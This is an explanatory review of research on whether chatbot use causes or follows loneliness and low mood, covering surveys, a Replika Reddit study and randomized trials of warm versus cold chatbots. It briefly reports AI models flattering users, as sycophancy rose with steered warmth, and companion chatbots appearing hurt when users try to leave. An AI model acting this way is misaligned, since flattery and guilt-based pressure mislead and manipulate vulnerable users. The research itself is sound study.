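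The typical power user triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations or never. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a handful of people did so in more than half of their conversations. Power users as a whole still triggered every classifier more often than randomly chosen voice users did, and they triggered some, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

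Among people who used voice mode on at least 14 days, signs of emotional attachment mostly stayed level or declined over the three months, though they grew in a small group. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use makes people attached, but it is weaker than it looks because one day of very heavy use was enough to count as a power user. Many may have qualified during an unusual week, such as after a breakup, and then returned to normal.

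The logs contain no measure of loneliness or depression, so we can't tell from them whether the emotional users were unhappy. A man who calls ChatGPT "darling" may be lonely or just joking. In the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, participants filled in questionnaires before they started, and those who were lonelier at that point went on to have more emotional conversations. People with fewer social contacts also chatted longer, but the correlation was only −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in time spent.

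A small emotional group could easily go unnoticed in a large survey. The one-point difference that Perlis and colleagues found could mean that nearly every daily user feels slightly worse, or that one in five scored five points higher and the rest were no different from non-users. Five points is often the difference between mild and moderate symptoms. The published averages do not show which explanation is closer to the truth.

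### Which came first?

People in distress do seek out chatbots. Ueda and colleagues found that American adults with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support, after adjustment for other traits. Part of this association is true almost by definition, since people without mental health concerns have little to discuss. But it shows that low mood gives people a reason to open a chatbot, and even a weak effect of this kind would be enough to explain the American survey's result. In that survey, 12.5% of people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 used AI daily, compared with about 9.5% of the rest, so depression would only need to lead three more people in every hundred to use AI daily.

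In OpenAI's work, people who wanted an emotional conversation apparently chose voice over text, which is a clear example of this kind of self-selection. In ordinary use, most of the EmoClassifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the researchers found no clear evidence that voice users expressed more emotion.

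These surveys give weaker support to the claim that chatbot use causes low mood. People who used chatbots several times a day were no more depressed than those who used them once a day, frequent use was not associated with depression among the Chinese students, and intensive users of Character.AI felt better on average. Chatbots could still do harm that these averages hide. They might help some people and hurt others, or help students with coursework while keeping them in their rooms all evening.

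A third factor could also cause both use and distress. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives social isolation as an example. Perlis and colleagues did not adjust for isolation, and the Character.AI results suggest it matters, because people with few confidants had lower wellbeing and were more likely to seek company from a chatbot. Losing a job could also lower someone's mood while giving them more free time and a reason to use ChatGPT, such as rewriting a CV.

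Ferguson points out that depressed people tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which would make depression appear linked to use even if it weren't. This is a strong objection to studies that ask people to recall their minutes of use. It is weaker here, because few people would confuse never using AI with using it every day, though some might well round "most days" up to "every day".

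These findings make it likely that at least part of the link exists because distress leads people to use chatbots more. Researchers can test whether use then adds to the distress by following the same people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, surveyed Character.AI users twice.

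## Does loneliness lead to chatbot use, or chatbot use to loneliness?

Loneliness and chatbot use probably each lead to the other, but the evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is firmer. In the largest year-long study, people who felt worse about their social lives, on either of two measures, later used chatbots more. Using chatbots more predicted feeling worse on only one of those measures.

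### How repeated surveys test direction

Suppose that four times in a year, a researcher asks Lena, the newcomer who talks to ChatGPT most evenings, how many evenings a week she chats with it and how lonely she feels on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | February | June | October | February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings of chatting per week | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Loneliness | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The researcher calculates Lena's averages, four evenings of chatting and four points of loneliness, and looks only at how far each answer is from them, so that fixed traits such as shyness don't affect the comparison. In June she is chatting more than usual but is still less lonely than usual, and by October she is lonelier than usual. Her chatting rose before her loneliness did, as it would if chatting made her lonely.

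One person's year could easily be a coincidence, so researchers combine everyone's answers and estimate two equations:

later loneliness = a × earlier loneliness + b × earlier use

later use = c × earlier use + d × earlier loneliness

Each quantity is measured relative to the person's own average. The terms with a and c account for the tendency of lonely spells and chatting habits to last. b measures how much lonelier than expected people are after a period of unusually heavy use, and d measures how much more than expected they chat after an unusually lonely period. If both are above zero, loneliness and chatbot use may each be increasing the other. Researchers call this approach a *cross-lagged panel model*.

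Researchers need at least three surveys to separate people's usual levels from their departures from those levels in this way. With two, they can adjust for people's starting levels, but this may not remove all the lasting differences between people.

Even repeated surveys can't rule out that a change during the study, such as a breakup, caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness. They also miss short-lived effects, such as a user feeling lonelier for two days after a long chat.

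### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. The 2,149 participants had an average age of 40, and half were in the UK (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, they reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, including asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations or looking for company. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey, and the average frequency hardly changed over the year.

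Participants also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated they had felt over the same four months. Those who felt more isolated at one survey tended to make more social use of chatbots by the next, and those who increased their social use tended to feel more isolated by the next. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk describes both links as small and about equal.

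The researchers then repeated the analysis with a broader measure of how connected people felt to others, and found only one of the two links again.

| Measure | Feeling worse predicts more chatbot use later | More chatbot use predicts feeling worse later |
|---|---|---|
| One question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No clear link |

Dunn's explanation is that the broader measure reflects a fairly stable view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use are unlikely to change, while feelings of isolation come and go more easily (Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). Lena might feel cut off this spring and still believe she has good friends.

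That is plausible, but the broader measure could change. Hedrih reports that people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, so the measure could detect at least one kind of social loss. If chatbot use also reduces people's sense of connection, its effect is probably smaller or slower than that of a breakup.

The single question may also partly measure chatbot use itself. Someone who now tells ChatGPT things she used to tell her sister might call herself emotionally isolated for that reason, even if she feels no worse than before. A longer questionnaire about friends, family and belonging would reduce this problem.

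It would be wrong to conclude that chatbots increase isolation but leave connection untouched. A link can be clear on one measure and fall just short on another even when the two are nearly the same size. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution, because exploratory work looks for patterns instead of testing one prediction fixed in advance. With two measures and two directions, there were at least four chances to find something. If no real links existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be

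1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

Three of the four tests found a link, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the link from loneliness to use appeared on both measures, while the link from use to loneliness appeared on only one question.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house, a breakup, a new relationship or becoming a parent. None was associated with more chatbot use afterwards, which makes such events a somewhat less likely general explanation for the results. But no list of events covers every change in people's lives, such as gradually losing touch with a close friend. For this reason, Folk told 404 Media that he would not call the results a "spiral", though he considers them suggestive of one.

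Many participants also missed surveys. Only 979 people completed all four, and about a third completed just one or two. If people dropped out when they were loneliest, the study would have missed some of the changes it was meant to detect.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that the study didn't compare AI use with any other activity. Folk and Dunn could have asked the same people how much television they watched or how often they played video games. If spending more evenings on those also predicted isolation four months later, the problem would be evenings spent alone and would have little to do with chatbots.

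### Character.AI users a year later

Most of Folk and Dunn's participants didn't use chatbots socially at all. *Living with AI Companions* instead surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app designed for social use, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. It measured their wellbeing, how intensively they used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

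Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the start used them 0.43 standard deviations more intensively a year later. They also later used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they did both at the start. Of the 331 people who still used chatbots, 173 described their relationship with them as some form of companionship in the first survey and 217 did in the second, so some people who start using chatbots for entertainment apparently come to see them as companions.

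Users' early chatbot use was only weakly linked to their wellbeing a year later. After adjusting for wellbeing at the start and for current use, the direct links were only −0.03 to −0.04 SD, and all of them could be due to chance.

They did find an indirect link with two steps. People who used chatbots more intensively at first tended to do so later, and people who did so later had lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two steps gives the size of the indirect link. The published figure for intensity is −0.03, so with a first step of about 0.43, the second must be about −0.07:

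0.43 × −0.07 ≈ −0.03.

For companionship and confiding, the indirect links were −0.02. All of these are tiny.

The second step is the weak one, because the same questionnaire measured both current use and current wellbeing. A man who became depressed in the ninth month and turned to Character.AI in the tenth would strengthen the link between use and low wellbeing, even though his low mood came first. Adjusting for how he felt a year earlier would not correct this, because he was not yet depressed then.

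The researchers tried to check this by estimating people's chatbot use between the two surveys from weighted mixtures of their first and second answers. The link with lower wellbeing persisted in every mixture but shrank as the first answer was given more weight. They take this as a sign that the result is robust. But mixing the two answers adds no information about the months between them, and the link would shrink in the same way if low wellbeing were driving people's current use.

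### Who came back

In the first survey of Character.AI users, described earlier, more intensive users felt better on average. A year later, they felt worse than less intensive users who had started with similar wellbeing. Dropout may partly explain this change. Intensive users and people with high wellbeing were both less likely to complete the second survey, so intensive users who felt good were among the least likely to return.

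Most of the losses occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them, and could not be contacted. The researchers estimated how likely each person was to return and adjusted their results accordingly. This adjustment is only as reliable as those estimates, and nobody knows whether the missing users had quit Character.AI, become attached to it or just stopped taking paid surveys.

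The dropouts also make the averages misleading. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only those who returned, many of whom were less happy to begin with.

Another 108 people completed the second survey but had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted their later use as zero, and found similar results when they left these people out.

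### Did chatbots replace time with people?

*Living with AI Companions* also tests for displacement. In the second survey, participants reported how much time per day they had spent with others in person over the past week, from less than 10 minutes to more than three hours. Those who used chatbots one SD more intensively reported 0.17 SD less time with people. People who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing, by about 0.14 SD for each SD of time. The product of the two is

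−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

According to the paper's summary, the links between chatbot use and wellbeing were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction", but the estimates fit this poorly. Taken at face value, time with people accounts for only about a quarter of the link between intensity of chatbot use and wellbeing. After the researchers accounted for that time, a link of −0.06 remained. This remaining link could be due to chance, but it can't be assumed to be zero.

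Displacement also requires a particular order of events, in which someone starts chatting more, then sees people less, then feels worse. The researchers asked about time with people only in the final survey, along with wellbeing and current chatbot use. One woman might have given up her choir to talk to a Character.AI chatbot, while another might have taken a remote job, missed her colleagues and only then downloaded the app. Both would report chatting a lot, seeing few people and feeling low, so their answers wouldn't show that only the first was a case of displacement.

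It would have helped if both surveys had asked about time with people, but a fall over the year would still need a comparison, because people were talking less long before ChatGPT. In an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, described by the Association for Psychological Science, the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 338 each year from 2005 to 2019. Some Character.AI users would probably have spent less time with others anyway. Experiments in which people stop using AI, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, can test more directly whether chatbot use displaces time with people.

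If displacement happens, lost time may not be the only reason. De Freitas suggests that some users come to feel responsible for their AI companions, which can express needs and appear hurt when a user tries to leave. They may then give the chatbot care they would otherwise give a friend or a grandchild. Future surveys could test this idea by checking whether people who feel guilty about closing the app see less of others than people who use it equally often for comfort but don't feel guilty about closing it.

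### Practical uses and feeling supported

Neither study provides much evidence about people who mainly use chatbots for practical tasks. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished between uses such as conversation, asking questions, seeking advice, programming and translation. At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT more questions or sought more advice from it tended to be lonelier, and lonelier people had lower wellbeing. Changes over the six months did not show the same link from ChatGPT use through loneliness to lower wellbeing.

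The researchers suggest that any effect on loneliness may be short-lived, but there may also have been no effect. A person with nobody to ask about a strange rash or a rude boss has more reason to ask ChatGPT, so lonely people would ask more questions even if the answers didn't change their loneliness. This explanation fits the more robust half of Folk and Dunn's results.

Programming was the exception. The wellbeing of people who used ChatGPT for it declined over the six months, and loneliness did not explain the link. The survey of students in Guangxi also found slightly more depressive symptoms among those who used AI for programming. Perhaps both results reflect the strain of technical work or study, or worry about the future of programming jobs. But when researchers test this many uses, one may well show a link by chance.

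One study found that chatbots might reduce loneliness. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 students in China three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The benefit appeared among students with strong support from family and friends but was unclear among those with little.

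Hu measured how supported students felt, not how much they chatted. Two students who each spend an hour a night with a chatbot may feel very different levels of support, so the result does not contradict a link between heavier use and loneliness. Hu's model also compares students with one another instead of with their own averages. Students who readily feel supported, by a roommate or a chatbot, might be less likely to become lonely regardless of chatbot use.

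### Before and after joining a Replika forum

People's old social media posts can show how they wrote before they had any reason to think about chatbots and loneliness. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected each person's Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

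They then looked for similar people in three other groups. The first had posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the second in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa. The third had posted in forums about films or cute animals and had not posted about AI. The researchers matched people on how often they posted, the words they used and how distressed they had sounded in the first year. They found suitable matches for 1,984 Replika users.

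Subtracting the change among ChatGPT users from the change among Replika users gives an estimate of the effect of taking up Replika, a method known as *difference-in-differences*. For example, if the share of lonely-sounding posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among ChatGPT users, the estimated effect would be 0.6 percentage points. Software trained on forums about loneliness, depression and similar problems classified the posts. The table gives the results in percentage points.

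| Signs of distress in posts | Compared with users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people who did not post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (could be chance) | +0.54 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

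The increases are small as a share of all posts but large relative to how rare such posts are. Yuan and colleagues separately compared the matched groups and estimated the difference in lonely-sounding posts at 63% to 106%.

Most of that difference seems to come from changes in the other groups. Loneliness barely changed among Replika users (+0.03) but fell in the other groups (−0.30 to −0.47). Matching may have produced some of this fall. To find matches for lonely Replika users, the researchers had to pick ChatGPT users who had sounded lonely that year. Some of them were probably having an unusually bad year and would tend to sound better the next year whatever they did. The pattern for suicidal thoughts is more worrying, because the figure for Replika users rose (+0.12) while the figures for the other groups fell.

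Subject matter could also have raised the scores. Once people began posting in a Replika forum, many wrote about affection, intimacy and needing someone to talk to. Software trained on a forum for lonely people may flag such posts even when the writer is content. The date of a first post also doesn't show when someone started using Replika. Some people may have used it happily for a year and joined the forum only when an update upset them.

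Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, and their accounts illustrate the hardest problem in telling cause from effect. Many had started when they were lonely, working remotely or unable to reach other support. One had lost a partner and then created a celebrity girlfriend on Character.AI who shared the partner's positive outlook. Someone in that position would probably write more about grief and loneliness over the following year with or without a chatbot, and matching them with someone whose posts were similar the year before could not account for a loss that had not yet happened.

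## What happens when people are assigned to use a chatbot for weeks?

On average, people feel a little less lonely right after chatting with a friendly chatbot. In the larger trials that lasted several weeks, this relief did not lead to better wellbeing.

Most of the longer trials randomly assigned people a kind of chatbot or a conversation topic but let them choose how long to chat. The trials therefore provide good evidence about how a chatbot's design affects people but much weaker evidence about the effects of heavy use.

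### Relief after fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) assigned online workers in April 2023 to spend 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot, chatting with another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with a chatbot that pretended to be human. Everyone rated statements about loneliness, such as "I feel left out", on a 100-point scale just before and just after.

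| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatting with a chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot helped about as much as the person did, though the person was a stranger from the same website. The largest fall, in the group with the disguised chatbot, is hard to interpret because the researchers counted only the 37% of that group who believed the chatbot was human. People who are easily convinced of this may also be easier to comfort.

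De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube did. The fall in the YouTube group could have been due to chance, but so could the gap between the two groups, which was 3.7 points with a standard error of about 2.4, based on the published statistics.

The participants also reported their loneliness both before and after talking to a cheerful chatbot, within half an hour, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In a later experiment, the researchers asked about loneliness only afterwards and still found a benefit. That makes guessing a less likely explanation, although people can guess the purpose of even a single question.

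How much a chatbot relieves loneliness depends heavily on how it behaves. In May 2024, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4 but with different instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. A formal assistant that offered no emotional responses reduced it by 2.1 points, and a basic tool for arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar made no clear difference. Someone who confides in a chatbot set up for office work may therefore get little comfort from it.

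The researchers attribute most of the difference to *feeling heard*, the sense that somebody has listened with attention and understanding. People rated the companion 71 out of 100 for this, the assistant 25 and the basic tool 12. But they rated feeling heard and loneliness at the same time, so someone who simply enjoyed the chat might have given better answers to both.

### A week of daily chats

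In another experiment, one group spent 15 minutes a day for seven days chatting with a caring chatbot that remembered details from earlier days. Another group only answered the loneliness questions. The first group's loneliness scores fell during each session, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average.

Most of this relief had gone by the next day. Going by the published coefficients, people's loneliness *before* each chat fell by about 1.35 points a day over the week, compared with 1.42 points among people who had no chatbot and only filled in a short questionnaire. So people who chatted daily got the same relief each time, but their underlying loneliness improved no faster. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that being asked every day how lonely one feels may itself come across as caring.

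More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the questionnaire group (14%), probably because a chat session took about 20 minutes and the questionnaire took one or two. People who got nothing from the chats had the most reason to leave, so their absence could make the chatbot look better than it was. But the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

The version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026) describes the benefit as "momentary reductions in loneliness". According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers claim relief "at least at the time scales of a day and a week". The experiment showed relief on each day of a week, but it did not show that the relief lasted a week, as that phrase could suggest.

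### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a longer trial, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak with a neutral voice, or speak with a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. They also randomly assigned the subject. Some people could talk about anything, some got a daily prompt on a personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got a daily prompt on an impersonal topic, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. These combinations made nine groups of about 109 people each.

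The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. It also reported that people given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own subjects. The October 2025 revision found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, but it did find that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

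One good reason to doubt the earlier differences was that they were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used the neutral voice scored 0.04 points lower than people who typed. Changing one of the eight answers by a single step moves the score by three times as much.

The March analysis also compared people who had chatted for the same length of time, but voice users tended to chat longer than people who typed. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen for a typist, while six minutes was typical for a voice user. Comparing the two brings back the kind of difference between people that random assignment had removed.

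The researchers also reported the differences with more precision than a trial of this size could plausibly achieve. With about 327 people using each way of talking, the March figures imply that the researchers could typically predict a person's final loneliness to within about 0.2 points. If so, hardly anyone could have changed more than one or two of their eight answers unexpectedly in four weeks. The analysis may have overstated the precision by counting several answers from the same person as if they came from different people.

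### The people who chatted longer

The link between heavier use and worse outcomes got more attention than the assigned conditions did. The table uses the March figures and shows how much worse outcomes were for each additional standard deviation of daily chat time. The last column compares each difference with how much participants varied at the first measurement.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference in points | Difference in SD |
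|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 | 0.04 |
| Contact with family and friends | 0–5 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 | 0.11 |

The researchers asked everyone to chat for five minutes, so participants chose any extra time themselves. As in a survey, a breakup during the month could explain both the extra chatting and the loneliness. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but that can't correct for a later event.

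The adjustment is also imperfect for people whose lives didn't change. Two women might both score 2.5 for loneliness at the start, although one is normally lonelier and was having an unusually good day. If her usual loneliness leads her to chat more, and her score rises to its usual level by week four, heavy use will seem to have made her lonelier.

Dependence and problematic use have the strongest links with chat time, which is unsurprising because people who miss a chatbot have a reason to open it more often. Even if these links were entirely causal, they would apply to fairly light use, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 27.7.

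The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT was good or bad for people overall, because every group used it. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also saw slightly less of other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could explain both. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign how long people chat, for example five minutes a day for some and an hour for others, and compare both groups with people who don't chat at all.

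### Turning warmth up and down

Companies can decide how friendly a chatbot is. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this choice in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations, recruited 2,028 British adults who resembled the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

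All of them used Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. The researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" it was. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, reveals things about itself, claims to have had human experiences and shows an interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding one is formal and keeps to the task.

To turn this style up or down, the researchers changed the numbers the model calculates as it reads a conversation. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes it through many layers of calculation. Using about 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, the researchers trained another list of numbers called a *steering vector*. Adding it to the model's own numbers at the 31st layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely:

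steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

λ sets the strength. Chance gave each participant a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 it is very warm and at −1 very cold.

The researchers steered the chatbot's warmth rather than simply writing "be warm" in its instructions, because users can often talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, chatbots with only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while strongly steered ones barely shifted. In a separate study, 297 people rated the chatbot as warmer at higher settings and its replies as about equally coherent.

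Steering the chatbot to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. On standard tests, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Participants with a warm chatbot therefore probably got more flattery too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

People were also randomly assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters or debate UK policy, and to use a chatbot that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes. Warm chatbots seemed to users to remember more, even when they had no memory of earlier conversations, perhaps because people expect a friend to remember them.

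### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between *liking* something (enjoying it) and *wanting* it (feeling driven to have it again). The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. For example, a smoker may get little pleasure from his twentieth cigarette of the day and still go out in the rain to buy more.

After every conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked people how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. In the first session, people rated the warm versions (those with a λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

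This fading is to be expected if much of the initial appeal was novelty. People may enjoy a chatbot's story about its childhood at first but tire of such stories by the third week. Cold replies have less novelty to lose, and people may come to appreciate quick answers.

To measure wanting, the researchers asked people every Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measure, which they call *separation distress*, was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones.

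Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is also normal in a good marriage for excitement to fade as attachment grows. They argue that the chatbot was different because people felt less connected and less well understood as the weeks passed, especially with warm versions. Spouses in a good marriage usually come to know each other better and feel better understood over time.

The rise in separation distress is less convincing than the gap between the warm and cold versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were about to end for good. On the second Friday, participants could expect to talk to the chatbot again on Monday, but on the fourth they couldn't, so they may in effect have been answering a different question. The ending can't explain why distress was higher with warm chatbots, though, because participants with either version faced it.

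People who had used warm versions also said they were 5.8 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to seek companionship from AI in future. Emotional conversations raised this intention by 7.5 points compared with policy debates. A single conversation with a warm chatbot had no clear effect a month later, so the change seems to require repeated use.

Attachment peaked below the warmest setting. A λ of 0.5 produced the most liking, the most distress at parting and the strongest wish for AI companionship, while the warmest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to score the replies of 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025. They estimate that the typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at a λ of about 0.3, not far below the setting people liked most.

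These results also suggest that a common way of training chatbots tends to overestimate how much warmth people want from a chatbot they use every day. Developers often have people compare replies within a single conversation and train the model to produce the kind they prefer, but warmth has its greatest advantage in the first conversation.

### How common was wanting without liking?

Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month. The table shows the share of participants in each combination.

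| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers worry about the 23.0% who liked the chatbot less but wanted it more, a pattern they describe as a possible sign of dependency. It is a very mild sign, because the classification depends only on the direction of each change. Someone whose liking fell by one point and whose distress rose by one point could count. Distress rose for 68.2% of people, partly because the trial was ending.

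The table also shows that liking and wanting tended to go together. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants. If that had nothing to do with whether their distress rose, the worrying combination would have occurred in

0.411 × 0.682 ≈ 28%

of people. It occurred in fewer than that. So the trial gives little reason to think that liking and wanting usually come apart when people use chatbots, though they clearly can.

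Warmth made people more likely to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This happened to roughly 25% of people who used a warm chatbot and 21% of those who used a cold one. The difference of 4.3 percentage points means about one extra case for every 23 people, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about one in 12. Emotional conversations had a similar effect. Among people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, there was about one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who debated policy with a cold one.

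### Saying goodbye

People may exaggerate or play down their feelings in a questionnaire, so the researchers also observed what participants did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so those who stayed to say goodbye received nothing extra for their time.

About 44% stayed. They had reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 versus 36 out of 100), which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real.

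Politeness could explain many of these goodbyes, since people are often polite to machines. To check this, the researchers gave 1,506 people in a separate study one session with the chatbot and then the same choice. People who had chatted for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as those who had one session. If 44% of the month-long users said goodbye, about 28% of the single-session users did. So perhaps two-thirds of the goodbyes would have happened after one conversation.

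Even the remaining third is uncertain, because participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people who sign up for 21 sessions may be more curious about AI, or more conscientious, than people who sign up for one. A conscientious person may say goodbye because it seems the proper way to finish.

Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots but also common with the coldest one, so the warm and cold versions did not clearly differ on average. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps some had hoped for a kind reply and got a formal one.

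### No lasting gain in health

Wanting a chatbot more would make sense if it did people good. To test whether it did, Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

Warm and cold chatbots had almost exactly the same effects. The difference was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude even a small difference of 0.2 SD.

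Warm chatbots improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. Similarly, people in the seven-day experiment felt better after each chat but did not improve over the week any faster than the comparison group.

What people talked about mattered more than how warm the chatbot was. After a month, people who discussed their feelings and personal problems had slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 SD. Kirk and colleagues call the result surprising. Perhaps arguing about transport or taxes distracts people from their troubles, while talking about a bad marriage every day keeps it on their minds.

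This difference could mean that emotional conversations did harm, or that policy debates did good and emotional conversations did nothing. To find out, the researchers compared both groups with people who had only one session. Emotional health was 0.09 SD better after a month of policy debates than after a single session, and about the same after a month of emotional conversations. They conclude that emotional conversations were probably a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

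That conclusion depends on the comparison that was not randomized, so only the difference between the two conversation topics is secure. Suppose that people who volunteer for a month of daily sessions would have improved by 0.05 SD more than the others anyway, because they enjoy having a routine. The emotional conversations would then have been slightly harmful and the policy debates slightly beneficial.

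The trial tested an ordinary chatbot, not a therapy chatbot, and most participants were not in crisis. Its averages could fail to show effects on a small number of vulnerable people. But if five to ten minutes a day with a warmer chatbot had noticeably helped or harmed the typical adult within a month, a trial of this size would very probably have detected it.

### A chatbot or a stranger

A more natural comparison for a lonely person is between talking to a chatbot and talking to another person. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia made this comparison with 296 first-semester students, many of whom had left their friends behind. Their trial appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the researchers randomly assigned each student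 to one of three activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know. Others chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

Only the students who texted another student were less lonely on day 15. 404 Media reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%. If they started near the average of 2.22 in Fang's trial, that would be a drop of about 0.2 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Using Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping a journal did.

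Students in both chat groups sent about eight to ten messages a day, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026), so the difference did not come from more frequent contact. Nor did it come from a lack of kindness from Sam, the chatbot, which expressed more empathy than the students did.

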